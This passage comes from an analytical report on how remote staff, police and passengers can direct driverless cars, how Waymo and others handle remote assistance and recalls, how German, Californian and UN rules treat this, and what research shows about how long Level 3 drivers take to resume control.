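| Zoox | Assess the scene, suggest a path | No | Worst case 333 ms | US |

Tesla is the clear exception. Its letter describes direct control by staff as a last resort, and the car's own system has to grant access. Direct control is meant to move a car quickly out of a bad position, such as across a junction, without waiting for a police officer or a Tesla employee to arrive. Tesla also checks the connection quality first and limits acceleration.

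Waymo rejects remote driving, but its shoulder tool slightly blurs the line between advising a car and driving it. An agent can use the tool to prompt a stopped car to creep forward at fixed steering angles and leave a fast traffic lane. Waymo says nobody has used it outside training.

Tesla's speed limit matters because the car keeps moving while signals travel between it and the remote operator. Suppose the video takes 300 milliseconds to reach the operator and the command takes as long to return. At 10 miles per hour, the car travels about 2.7 metres during that delay, not counting the operator's reaction time. At 30 miles per hour, it would travel 8 metres, or about two car lengths. Markey's staff cite research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but Tesla, the only one of the seven companies that allows it, did not disclose its delay.

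Markey's staff have much the same worry about delays in remote advice, but the concern is weaker there. They correctly point out that the delay to Waymo's overseas agents is two-thirds longer than to its American ones. But the difference is a tenth of a second in an exchange that takes several seconds, and the car does not need the answer to avoid a collision. They acknowledge that no research has identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance.

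Their complaint about licences deserves more attention, because many questions to an agent depend on road rules. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and need only a Philippine driving licence, while the other six companies generally require an American one. Waymo trains its overseas agents on local road rules and retests all of its agents every six months. A licence is a crude test of whether an agent knows the rules, and Waymo's certification may well be a better one, but the company has published no error rates that could be used to check this. The agent who gave the wrong answer in Austin was in Michigan, so the overseas staff did not cause that mistake.

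The companies also differ in how they manage staff fatigue. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts with breaks, while May Mobility's work less than eight hours and take a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes. Neither company offers evidence about how these schedules affect the quality of the advice.

### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany gives the remote person a more formal role. Its Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, allows driverless vehicles in approved operating areas only if a "technical supervisor" is available. The supervisor is a human who can switch off the driving system and approve certain manoeuvres, but does not have to watch the vehicle continuously.

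Suppose a broken-down lorry blocks a lane and the only way past is across a solid white line. Under the Act, a vehicle that could continue only by breaking a traffic rule must first put itself into a minimal risk condition. It then proposes a manoeuvre to the supervisor, along with the data needed to judge it, and the supervisor decides whether to approve it. The vehicle must still check an approved manoeuvre and must not carry it out if doing so would endanger anyone.

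Either the person or the vehicle can therefore block the manoeuvre. The person decides whether the circumstances justify an exception to the rule, and the vehicle determines whether it can make the manoeuvre safely. May Mobility's agents can similarly approve choices that take the vehicle outside its pre-approved behaviour. A Waymo car, by contrast, may decide what to do before any agent replies.

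The German scheme makes it clear who authorised an unusual manoeuvre, which should help after a crash. It also lets the supervisor stop the vehicle, which isn't really advice. In Shi and colleagues' terms, approving a manoeuvre is remote assistance and switching off the system is remote intervention. But the approval procedure, like any other that relies on a request from the vehicle, doesn't help when the system fails without signalling it.

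Germany regulates remote driving separately, under an ordinance in force since 1 December 2025 that permits it for a five-year trial in approved operating areas. The person at the control station steers and brakes, and is legally the vehicle's driver. A technical supervisor who approves a path around a lorry is not driving, but would be if they steered the vehicle remotely. A company whose staff did both would presumably have to satisfy both sets of rules.

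Waymo may have to adapt its procedure to this law. AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) reported in August that the company would soon begin mapping a German city's streets and testing there with specialist drivers. Those tests don't need a technical supervisor, but a driverless service would.

### How often people help, and what companies should disclose

All seven companies declined to tell Senator Markey how often their remote staff intervene. His staff called this "a stunning lack of transparency" and argued that a car that often needs human help is less autonomous than its maker suggests. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that Markey asked the US road safety regulator to investigate.

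Waymo replied that the raw number of requests "is not material" to understanding how well its system performs, because the car resolves the vast majority before an agent answers. It added that requests per mile have fallen and that the detailed figures are trade secrets.

Waymo is right about the raw count of requests. Suppose two fleets each drive a million miles. The first sends 1,000 requests, resolves 900 before anyone replies, and changes its plan 30 times because of the other 100. The second sends 200 requests, waits for every reply, and changes its plan 150 times. People alter the second fleet's driving five times as often, even though it sends a fifth as many requests. Publishing only the number of requests could also make the roads less safe by giving companies a reason to program their cars to ask for help less often.

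The same question in Markey's letter also asked what proportion of sessions led to human input that altered the vehicle's driving plan. Waymo withheld that figure as well as the raw count. The proportion would have distinguished the two fleets, so Waymo's objection is a good reason to publish more numbers.

The staffing figures give a rough upper limit on human attention per ride. With about 70 agents on duty around the clock, Waymo had 11,760 agent-hours a week in February 2026, when its cars provided more than 400,000 rides a week. Even if every agent was busy every minute, that is at most about 106 seconds per ride, too little for people to have been secretly driving the cars. The limit is consistent with agents giving several short answers on every ride or one answer in every 20 rides, which would be very different services.

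Motional came closest to giving a useful number, writing in its letter that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. The drop suggests that the software has improved at getting around obstacles. It doesn't show that the cars need less help overall, because the share can fall while the total number of interactions stays the same or rises.

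A useful disclosure would start with miles driven and requests sent, broken down by city and type of road. It would exclude trivial tasks such as cleanliness checks, or at least list them separately. It would then give the number of requests that agents answered, how many of those answers changed what the vehicle did, and how many the vehicle rejected. Response times should run from request to answer and include the slowest 1%.

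The most valuable figures would probably be the number of wrong answers and how often the vehicle acted on them. Companies should also report each time staff ordered a stop or took direct control, and each known case where the vehicle should have asked for help but didn't. These missed requests are the hardest to count, but a company could estimate them by reviewing complaints from passengers, police and road crews, along with a random sample of trips.

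May Mobility objected that the figures are not comparable because companies measure them differently. A regulator could fix this by setting common definitions. The trade-secret objection is somewhat convincing for detailed logs and operating manuals, which a company could show to the regulator in confidence, but much less so for a yearly rate per million miles.

An audit can supply some of the missing assurance. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD examined Waymo's remote assistance programme and spent several days at one of its centres. It confirmed that Waymo's policies and practices followed the industry's best-practice guide. Such an audit checks whether staff receive the right training and stay within their role, but it does not replace data on how often their answers are wrong.

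Legislation could require some of this. In January, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced the AV Safety Data Act, which would require companies to report miles travelled, unplanned stoppages and injuries. Those figures would help, but they would not show whether a person had influenced the vehicle's decision. After the companies replied, the office promised a further bill with standards for the location and qualifications of remote staff, network delay and reporting. The federal exemption under which Zoox already operates is a limited precedent, because it expressly permits remote guidance and attaches training and reporting requirements to it.

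## The view that people at the scene should be able to direct the vehicle

Supporters of the fourth view would let police officers, firefighters and road workers direct a driverless vehicle, and would let passengers at least stop it. An officer at a junction sees the road directly and often knows what is about to happen there, such as which queue will move next or that a fire engine is two streets away, whereas a remote assistant sees the road through the car's cameras, usually after the car has sent a question.

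### Why a command differs from advice

The best argument for this view rests more on the authority of people at the scene than on what they can see. When a highway patrol officer holds back traffic so that a colleague can pick up debris, the officer's decision closes the road, even if no cone, sign or map entry marks the closure. The car's software therefore can't determine more accurately than the officer whether the lane is open. A remote assistant, by contrast, can be wrong about whether a school bus has its signals on, so it makes sense for the car to check the answer.

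The Vienna Convention already requires human drivers to obey officials who are directing traffic, and ranks those officials' instructions above signs, lights and the ordinary rules. People working on the road rely on drivers to follow these instructions. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, describes the danger of a driverless car on a stretch of road that workers or police think is effectively closed.

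Emergency services and cities have pressed this view hardest. Concerns from San Francisco's public safety officials led to AB 1777, a 2024 state law, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The Office of Assemblymember Phil Ting (2024), who wrote the law, said it would improve the communication and safety tools emergency crews need to do their job in time. Some researchers also see a weakness in automated vehicles, including Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco, who thinks they are safer than human drivers but often can't understand context, as quoted in WPXI's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026).

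People at the scene have five main ways to direct a car.

| Channel | Who has authority to use it | What the car or company must recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Hand signal, or a patrol car blocking the road | Police, and road workers within their work zone | The signal, which vehicles it is for, and whether the person may give it |
| Voice contact with the operator | Emergency officials | Who is calling, about which car, and what they want it to do |
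| Electronic order to clear an area | Emergency officials | A genuine message, the boundary of the area, and how long the order lasts |
| Driving the car by hand | Police and firefighters | That the person in the driver's seat is a responder |
| Stop request | Passengers, for their own trip | The request, and a suitable place to stop |

### An officer the car could no longer see

On 8 May 2026, a Waymo car reached an intersection where officers were directing traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), citing Waymo's filing for recall 26E087, reports that an officer signalled the car to stop, and it did. Crossing traffic then briefly blocked the car's view of the officer. The intersection appeared clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

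The car had recognised the gesture and obeyed it, but it misjudged how long the order lasted. A driver who loses sight of an officer behind a passing bus normally assumes that the order to stop still applies. The officer may also have been able to see the other vehicle when the car could not, in which case an apparently clear intersection was no reason to go.

Some invented numbers show how software might handle the gap. Suppose officers hold each queue for 45 seconds on average, and a hold is equally likely to end at any moment. If a bus blocks the car's view for three seconds, the chance that the officer has released the queue in that time is

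1 − e^(−3/45), or about 6%

The order therefore still stands 94% of the time, and waiting for the officer to reappear takes three seconds. If something blocks the view for a minute, the chance that the officer has released the car rises to 74%. A car that kept following the order indefinitely would stay stopped at the intersection after the officer had left. The software needs to retain an order for a while and then get help, and a long gap in the view seems a good time to send a question to a remote assistant.

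Waymo began sending out a software update in mid-September, four months after the crash, according to AutoSpies. The Straits Times reports that Waymo finished the update on 6 November, about two weeks before the recall became public. The recall, like the closed-lane one filed on the same day, appears to cover the whole driverless fleet. It is based on a single collision, which isn't enough to tell how often the cars misjudged an officer's signals.

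### A patrol car as the signal

On the day Waymo finished that update, another of its cars encountered a police command given without hand signals, a California Highway Patrol "traffic break" on northbound Interstate 280 in the San Francisco area. Hogan explains that in a traffic break, one or more patrol cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes, and everyone else has to stay behind them. Few drivers have learned a rule for this. Hogan was confused the first time, but slowed down and stayed back.

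Responding correctly is harder for software because flashing lights call for different responses in different situations. A driver should move over for a patrol car on the shoulder and let an ambulance through from behind. In a traffic break, drivers should stay behind the patrol car even if the gap beside it is wide enough to drive through.

Potter reports in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* that officers were holding traffic near John Daly Boulevard while they cleared debris. A passenger in another vehicle filmed the Waymo car edging towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitating. An officer then swerved into the gap. AutoSpies adds that the car briefly used the shoulder. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* reports that the highway patrol confirmed several officers used their vehicles to block the car, which then stayed back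 with the other traffic.

The officers improvised the block, and the highway patrol had no contact with Waymo before or after the incident, according to Potter. No one used the electronic or telephone channels. Hogan doubts that the car would have hit anything if it had got through, which is plausible given how well Waymo's cars generally avoid collisions. But Hogan also recalls seeing a lone trooper control six lanes, and a trooper doing that would have found it much harder to chase down a car as well. The incident was one of two that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) cited when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways.

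### California's 2026 rules

The DMV adopted the most detailed American rules on these matters on 28 April 2026, partly to carry out AB 1777. Since 1 July, companies have had to staff a dedicated phone line for emergency officials whenever their cars are on public roads, and provide a two-way voice link for officials standing near a car. An employee who knows the car's situation must answer either one within 30 seconds. Officials wanted a limit because of delays like the one described in the Assembly committee's briefing, in which a dispatcher who called Waymo during a San Francisco power cut in December 2025 spent 53 minutes on hold.

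Under the statute, which FindLaw reproduces, the remote employee must not only answer but also be able to immobilise the car, let the official move it, or make it move as the official directs. The last of these fits poorly with the advice-only view, because Waymo's staff propose a path that the car may reject. They can reliably carry out an officer's direction only if the software gives it more weight than ordinary advice.

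Thirty seconds is quick when a car is parked across a fire hose, but a car travelling at 65 miles per hour on a freeway covers almost 900 metres in that time. An officer weaving a patrol car across the lanes could also hardly place the call.

Officials can also send companies an electronic order to keep cars out of an area, called an emergency geofencing message. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) states that no more cars may enter the area and that those already inside must leave. The company has two minutes from receiving the message to instruct its fleet, but some cars may still be driving out when that time expires. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the official sets how long the order lasts and can extend it.

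An area order has a big advantage over a hand signal because the cars don't have to recognise anything at the scene. It suits a large fire that will last for hours, but is less useful in the opening minutes of an emergency, before anyone has had time to draw a boundary. In December, according to Police1, a Waymo car drove through a Los Angeles police standoff while officers held a suspect at gunpoint. An order could have kept the car away only if someone had been free to send it early enough.

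If a car has an override system that lets a person inside move it, the company must give police and firefighters access. This is an exception to Waymo's usual design, which stops anyone in the driver's seat from taking over. Companies must also write a plan that tells responders how to approach the car, check whether it is in automated mode, immobilise it and disconnect its power. The override doesn't depend on the software's understanding of the scene, but a responder has to turn away from the emergency to move the car.

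A state bill, SB 1246, would have companies send "local incident technicians" to emergencies to do part of that job. California State Assembly analysts write that a technician could deal with officials about the car and move it if necessary. According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026), the Senate had passed the bill by 27 votes to 9 before an Assembly hearing in June.

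Under the DMV's rules, an officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can also issue a notice of noncompliance to its manufacturer. The officer leaves the notice where the car's registration papers are kept. The manufacturer must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer marks the driving as dangerous. The DMV may then request video and driving data.

The committee's briefing finds some obvious gaps in this process. The rules set no penalty for a notice, whereas a human driver would pay a fine and might eventually lose their licence. The police don't have to send the DMV a copy of the notice, and have no clear way to check that the company did. The notices may be more useful as evidence for the DMV, which Ting's office expected to adjust permits when the same problem kept recurring.

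Previously, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a company's permit, which it did sparingly. It can now also limit the company's fleet size, hours, roads, speeds or weather conditions, or require a person in the vehicle. The November freeway ban is one such restriction. The DMV can therefore change where a whole fleet may drive in response to a mistake that officers notice at the roadside, but only after the cars have made it several times.

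### What a passenger can do

Elliot Slade's ride through a work zone on Highway 101 shows how little the people closest to a car may be able to do. He was travelling home with his fiancée, apparently in one of the seven Bay Area entries on 18 May. The Western Journal's *Thousands of Self-Driving Cars Recalled After Vehicles Drove Through Construction Zones* (2026) relays what Slade told a television station, that the car went through the cones and then sped up. A highway patrol officer chased it, shouting "Stop Waymo."

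Slade was convinced that he and his fiancée were going to die. The car eventually left the highway and drove into a residential neighbourhood, according to CBS News, and Waymo later gave him three free rides worth up to $40 each. This is one passenger's account, but Waymo's recall filing supports the central part of it.

Slade could see the signs and lights, and the officer clearly wanted the car to stop, but neither could make it stop in time. Robotaxis generally have a button that passengers can press to ask the car to pull over, and California has required a voice link between passengers and remote staff since 2018. A stop request is easy for the car to recognise but harder to interpret, because a passenger who wants to get out at a café may press the same button as one who has just seen road workers ahead.

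A separate alarm button could help the car judge the scene, even if the passenger has no authority over the road. In the earlier example, a detector flags 95 closed lanes and 500 open ones, so a flagged lane has a 16% chance of being closed. If passengers pressed the alarm in 10% of those closed lanes and 0.1% of the open ones, they would press it about 9.5 times in closed lanes and 0.5 times in open ones. A lane with both a flag and an alarm would then have a 95% chance of being closed. These numbers are invented, but the alarm is valuable because passengers and the detector tend to make different mistakes.

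A passenger's alarm would often come too late to keep the car from entering the scene, and there would be no alarm if the car were empty or the passenger asleep. Some passengers would also press the button for fun. A car could respond to an alarm by slowing down and connecting the passenger to a remote assistant, which would do little harm if the alarm were false.

### The UN's guidance on road safety agents

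In June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted global rules now called Regulation No. 185. A companion guidance document covers "road safety agents", such as police officers. *ADS guidance and interpretation*, GlobalAutoRegs' summary of one proposal for that document, gives examples of agents' instructions: pull over, give way, stop after a collision, move out of the way, avoid a particular road, and do not overtake. An agent might give these by lights, siren, loudspeaker or written sign.

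Under this proposal, the driving system must have strategies to detect and respond to such instructions, but it doesn't have to carry out every instruction itself. A car with a fallback user may hand control to that person. The manufacturer may also rely on remote intervention or let the agent drive. A July proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, adds that switching off the automation is an appropriate response if it allows one of these methods to work.

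A rival proposal, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would have allowed less flexibility. It would have made the driving system always responsible for both detecting and responding to instructions, and would have removed the examples of remote intervention until a later phase of work.

The rival proposal is right about urgent instructions. An order not to overtake is useless if the car has to contact a remote employee before it complies, as drivers found on Interstate 280. But an instruction to make way for a fire crew may require the car to mount a kerb or reverse down a one-way street, which a person could probably manage better. It would be reasonable to require the car itself to obey any order to stop, slow down or stay back, and to allow other methods for other instructions.

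Agents' instructions and signals also vary by country, according to another proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs, so a car that can interpret officers' signals in Phoenix might not be able to in Munich. The drafters planned to submit the guidance to the forum in November 2026 for adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs, and have listed road safety agents as a topic for their next phase. The American road safety regulator is moving more slowly, and is taking comments until July 2027 on voluntary guidance that may include chapters on emergency responders and work zones.

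### Impostors, conflicting orders and forbidden roads

Hogan notes that someone who isn't a police officer might wave a car through a red light. The car can't inspect a badge, and an impostor could buy a high-visibility jacket cheaply.

How much proof the car needs should depend on what the person wants it to do. Obeying a false order to stop usually causes a short delay, while obeying a false order to cross a red light could kill someone. So the car should stop for almost anyone, but look for more evidence, such as a uniform, a patrol car nearby and other drivers obeying the same person, before it breaks a rule on a stranger's say-so. It should also keep checking for crossing traffic, since even a real officer can overlook a cyclist.

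This doesn't fully answer the objection, because people can abuse an order to stop too. In 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. A car that stops for anyone also lets a stranger trap the passenger inside. A remote employee could look at the person through the cameras and let the car move again if the order seems false, but that would reintroduce the delay and the chance of a wrong answer. Electronic orders need much stronger checks than gestures, because a forged one could redirect every car in a district.

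Commands can also conflict. If an officer waves traffic through a red light, the law already requires drivers to follow the officer. The case is harder when two officers give opposite signals, and the car should then follow the more cautious signal until somebody clears up the confusion. If an officer holds a car inside an area that an electronic order requires it to leave, the car should obey the officer for the moment, because the officer can see the road and the person who drew the boundary probably can't.

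A command can also conflict with the car's own judgement. It seems right to let the car refuse an order to go when it detects a person in its path, much as Germany's rules let a vehicle reject a manoeuvre that its technical supervisor has approved. There is far less reason to let it refuse an order to stop. The Interstate 280 car may well have been able to use the opening safely, but it still should not have used it.

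Hogan also asks what happens if police direct a robotaxi onto a highway where it isn't allowed to drive. California has addressed a version of this problem for heavy driverless trucks. Its rules generally keep them off local roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, but make an exception when first responders direct them there. The exception doesn't make the truck's software any better at driving on a narrow street. For a Waymo car in California, an officer's order to detour onto a freeway would also conflict with the DMV's ban, in effect since November.

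The car should probably stop before the detour and contact its operator, who can ask the officer for another route. If no other route exists, a responder or a company technician can drive the car out manually. A vehicle built without a steering wheel would need remote help or a tow truck instead.

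## Whether a driver can take back control in time

After a takeover request, a Level 3 driver who has been watching a film may have ten seconds or less to start driving competently. Supporters of handing over control with a warning think drivers can do this, while Waymo and others prefer to build cars that don't need a driver to take over. Both sides can cite experiments because drivers in them respond in under three seconds on average, but a few take much longer.

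### How researchers measure a handover

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driver looks up 0.7 seconds after the request, grips the wheel at 1.6 seconds, turns it by more than two degrees at 2.5 seconds, and starts swerving to avoid the obstacle at 4.1 seconds. Researchers have used each of these moments to measure how fast a driver responds. Takeover time normally means the time until the driver turns the wheel by more than two degrees, which is 2.5 seconds here. *Toward Computational Simulations of Behavior During Automated Driving Takeovers* (McDonald, Alambeigi and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 83 articles and found several other measures, such as the first glance at a side mirror and the moment the driver uses the turn signal.

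Even the time to a driver's first input depends on the threshold for counting one. The usual threshold is two degrees of steering or 10% of pedal travel. *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) uses one degree or 1%, which would give the same driver a shorter time.

Researchers also measure the quality of the takeover, because none of these times shows whether the driver did the right thing. Each measure of quality has a weakness.

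| Measure of quality | What it captures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Highest sideways or braking acceleration | How violently the driver steered or braked | Some emergencies call for hard braking |
| Minimum time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) | How close the car came to hitting something | A figure for the hazard ahead ignores traffic behind |
| Variation in lane position | How steadily the driver held the lane | A sensible lane change also raises it |
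| Gaze | Whether the driver looked at the road and mirrors | People can look at a hazard without understanding it |
| Crashes | The outcome that matters most | Rare, so a study needs many takeovers |

Only seven of the studies that McDonald and colleagues list counted crashes, compared with sixteen that measured sideways acceleration.

A driver who responds quickly can easily respond badly. Someone who swerves after one second may not have checked the mirror for cars in the next lane, as someone who took three seconds might have. Marios Sekadakis and George Yannis found in a recent meta-analysis of 51 studies that shorter takeover times went with harder braking and steering, less steady lane-keeping and moderately more crashes, according to a summary by NRSO, a road safety observatory in Athens.

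A short takeover time is poor evidence of a safe handover, because drivers respond fastest in urgent situations, which are also the ones that need hard braking and most often end badly. For the same reason, the link between fast takeovers and crashes doesn't prove that hurrying causes crashes.

### What makes drivers slower or faster

In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants and found an average take-over time of 2.72 seconds. Their most useful results come from comparing two conditions within the same study, such as drivers with and without a phone in their hands, because the rest of the experiment stays the same.

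| Change in conditions | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| A longer time budget | 1.35 seconds slower |
| A handheld device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| A visual task that leaves the hands free, compared with no task | 0.29 seconds slower |
| Other traffic nearby* | 0.49 seconds slower |
| The driver's second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 second faster |
| A request that the driver can anticipate* | 0.54 seconds faster |
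| Any request, compared with none | 0.58 seconds faster |
| A sound or vibration, compared with a visual signal alone* | 1.41 seconds faster |

*Five or fewer studies.

A handheld device slows a takeover mainly because the driver has to put it down first. McDonald and colleagues describe a driver who must find somewhere to put the phone, move it there, and then reach for the wheel. Handheld devices also make the driving itself worse, with larger deviations from the lane and smaller gaps to other vehicles. Zhang and colleagues concluded that drivers should not use them if a takeover could be urgent. This supports the British approach of allowing the car's built-in screen but not a mobile phone.

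Once an alert includes a sound or vibration, its exact form matters much less. In one experiment that McDonald and colleagues cite, using several kinds of signal together saved only 0.2 seconds compared with using one. Vibrating the left side of the seat or wheel to suggest a direction did not make drivers move left.

Some alerts also explain the problem or recommend an action, and drivers who receive them generally make safer decisions about braking. A message that the left lane is closed, for example, could save a driver from having to work that out from a row of cones. But the message has to be short and leave the driver's view clear. When one research team projected its explanation over the driver's view of the road for the entire warning period, drivers took longer to respond.

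Drivers take over faster with practice, so many published average takeover times are probably too low. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several conditions, so most of their takeovers were not their first. An owner whose car makes its first urgent request after three uneventful months will probably be slower. Zhang and colleagues recommended putting more effort into training drivers and less into inventing new alerts, which seems right given these numbers.

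They found no clear effect of age, perhaps because older drivers compensate for slower reflexes by being more cautious.

Sekadakis and Yannis's results partly conflict with these. In their analysis, takeover times were about 11% shorter for each step up in traffic volume and 37% longer when the request was urgent. McDonald and colleagues cite an analysis in which takeover times peaked at about 16 vehicles per kilometre. On an emptier road, drivers can quickly see that they have room to change lanes, and on a busier one they can see that they must brake, but in between they have to think about which to do. This may explain the disagreement over traffic, since two analyses could find opposite effects if their studies covered different ranges of traffic.

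The conflict over urgency is harder to explain. Comparisons across studies can mix the effect of urgency with other differences between experiments, so comparisons within studies are probably a better guide. In those, drivers respond faster when they have less time.

### Why a longer warning makes drivers slower but often safer

McDonald and colleagues plotted takeover time against time budget for warnings of 3 to 30 seconds. Each extra second of warning added about 0.27 seconds to the average takeover time. If *B* is the time budget and *k* is a constant that depends on the situation, the average time left after the driver's first input is

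*B* − (*k* + 0.27 × *B*) = 0.73 × *B* − *k*

A driver given one more second of warning takes about a quarter of a second longer to act, which leaves the rest of the added time for steering and braking.

Liang and colleagues collected results from experiments that show the same trade-off. Gold and colleagues (2013) tested drivers at 120 km/h, and Wu and colleagues (2024) at 60 km/h.

| Experiment | Time budget | Average takeover time | Time left |
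|---|---|---|---|
| Gold and colleagues | 5 s | 2.10 s | 2.90 s |
| Gold and colleagues | 7 s | 2.89 s | 4.11 s |
| Wu and colleagues | 3 s | 2.07 s | 0.93 s |
| Wu and colleagues | 7 s | 2.98 s | 4.02 s |
| Wu and colleagues | 11 s | 3.47 s | 7.53 s |
| Wu and colleagues | 15 s | 3.08 s | 11.92 s |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the slower responses to how quickly drivers choose to act rather than how quickly they can. A driver with plenty of time may adjust the seat, check the mirrors and look for a gap before touching the controls. With a short warning, the same driver acts before looking. In the studies that McDonald and colleagues reviewed, shorter warnings led to harder braking and steering, less steady lane-keeping, closer approaches to other vehicles and more crashes.

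Extra warning time stops helping at some point, and Liang and colleagues propose that beyond that point the outcome slowly gets worse. A driver who gets a request to take over long before anything is visibly wrong may take it for a false alarm. This decline is still a hypothesis, and they call for experiments to measure it.

Experimenters have recommended warnings of 5 to 15 seconds. With a takeover time of 2.65 seconds, these warnings would leave drivers an average of six more seconds, which implies an average warning of almost nine seconds. But some experimenters judged a warning by whether it prevented crashes, and others by whether drivers felt comfortable.

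Most of these experiments involved an emergency. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton studied the more ordinary case, in which the car asks the driver to take over but there is no immediate danger and drivers can do so at their own pace. McDonald and colleagues cite this work as evidence that the difference between urgent and non-urgent handovers is particularly large. Liang and colleagues report that Eriksson and Stanton concluded the common seven-second warning may be too short for most drivers in real handovers.

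Non-urgent takeovers can be very slow. In one experiment that Zhang and colleagues describe, drivers who saw a 60-second countdown took an average of 19.8 seconds to take over. They could have responded sooner, but the car had given them a minute. The 17-second responses that Waymo cited when it gave up on standby drivers are alarming if those drivers had to take over within ten seconds, but much less so if they had no reason to hurry.

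### A work zone with four to ten seconds' warning

*Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a situation much like the one in Waymo's recalls, except that the simulated car detected the closed lane and requested help.

In one experiment, 41 people aged 20 to 35 from a local university each sat in the cabin of a real BYD car surrounded by a curved screen. The car drove itself at 100 km/h in the leftmost lane of a motorway until it approached a work zone that blocked the lane. The driver had to take over by pressing the brake, slow down, and move into the traffic on the right, which was travelling at about 80 km/h.

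The takeover request came 4, 6, 8 or 10 seconds before the car would reach the work zone. Until then, the driver watched the road, watched a video on a tablet, played a game on a phone or read a book. Sun and colleagues also varied the gaps in the traffic, the loudness and pitch of the alert, whether text appeared with it, and whether it mentioned the roadworks and the vehicles behind. After a 15-minute practice drive, each person did 32 takeovers in a balanced order, for a total of 1,312.

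About 27% of these takeovers ended in a crash. Sun and colleagues analysed 200 collisions, which they put at about 57.3% of the total, so there were roughly 349 in all.

One of the crashes followed a quick response. The driver had eight seconds' warning and braked after about one second, 190 metres from the work zone, which was an excellent takeover by the usual measure. The car continued straight for 100 metres, then began to move into the lane to its right. A vehicle approaching from behind in that lane hit the car 9.4 seconds after the takeover, 45 metres before the work zone.

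The car covered 145 metres in those 9.4 seconds, an average of only 55 km/h. Braking gave the driver more time before the work zone but left the car much slower than the traffic it needed to join. Sun and colleagues think the driver misjudged the vehicle behind and then accelerated too hesitantly. The driver had plenty of time to press a pedal but wasn't sufficiently aware of the traffic behind them.

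The 27% figure is not a crash rate for real Level 3 cars, because every trial required a difficult merge, nobody could get hurt, and drivers could take over only by braking, which may have made the merge harder. A real car could also slow down while it waited for a response. On the other hand, these drivers were young, rested and well practised, and knew a request was coming.

### Why the average driver is the wrong guide

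A car that allows the average driver enough time to take over will leave many others with too little. Takeover times have a long tail because they can't fall below zero, but some people take several times the average.

Zhang and colleagues also found that takeover times varied more widely in groups with longer average times. The correlation between the average and the standard deviation, a measure of that variation, was 0.82. Heavy traffic or a distracting task that slows the average driver therefore tends to slow the slowest drivers even more.

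In an experiment by Körber and colleagues (2016), whose results Liang and colleagues tabulate, young drivers in light traffic with no other task took back control in an average of 2.58 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.97. In heavy traffic and during a phone conversation, they took an average of 3.66 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.24.

Suppose a driver needs four seconds after the first input to get safely past the hazard. Liang and colleagues cite one study in which four seconds was the shortest interval that kept collisions to an acceptable rate. Suppose also that takeover times follow a log-normal distribution, which is common for data with a long right tail.

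| | Light traffic, no task | Heavy traffic, phone conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Average takeover time | 2.6 s | 3.7 s |
| Time by which 99% of drivers have responded | 5.6 s | 7.5 s |
| Warning that gives the average driver four seconds to act | 6.6 s | 7.7 s |
| Warning that gives 99% of drivers four seconds to act | 9.6 s | 11.5 s |

If the warning is timed for the average driver, about 43% of drivers in either column get less than the four seconds they need. To cover 99% of drivers, the warning must come three seconds earlier in the easy case and almost four seconds earlier in the hard one. Even these estimates are optimistic, because drivers would use up part of any extra warning time before acting.

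Zhang and colleagues point out that the average takeover times reported in studies of an approaching collision leave out the worst cases, because a driver who never responds has no takeover time. In their lecture slides *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020), Martens and Zhang describe collisions as outliers in the distribution of takeover times.

Giving 99% of drivers enough time to take over is a low standard for a large fleet. If cars issued a million urgent requests a year, 10,000 of those requests would still leave the driver too little time. Zhang and colleagues warn that their analysis can't show how much warning is safe, and that accidents may come from drivers slower to take over than the 99.999th percentile, such as someone who has fallen asleep. No practical warning will give a sleeping driver enough time.

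### Predicting whether a driver is ready

A car could estimate how long its own driver will need to take back control. Liang and colleagues suggest warning the driver early enough to cover the predicted takeover time plus a safety buffer. A driver holding a book might get 14 seconds' warning before a motorway exit, while one already watching the road might get eight.

A car can give a driver the time they are predicted to need only if it detects the event early enough. If the driver is predicted to need nine seconds and an obstacle is too close to allow that, the car could use the prediction to decide to brake immediately or not to hand over control at all.

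Predicting a good takeover is also harder than predicting a quick one. Sun and colleagues note that hands on the wheel and eyes on the road are only weakly related to a safe takeover. One system they cite used many kinds of sensor data to classify drivers' takeover intention, timing and driving quality, with accuracies of 83% to 96%. But another, which predicted good or bad control from a three-second window, scored only 64% on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms.

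One approach keeps making predictions after the driver has taken over. It uses a simulated driver with three human weaknesses: it misjudges distances, reacts strongly to objects that are rapidly getting closer, and acts after a delay. During a takeover, the software runs 20 versions of this simulated driver, each with different degrees of these weaknesses. It compares them with what the real driver did in the past half-second, gives more weight to those that match best, and uses them to forecast the next three seconds.

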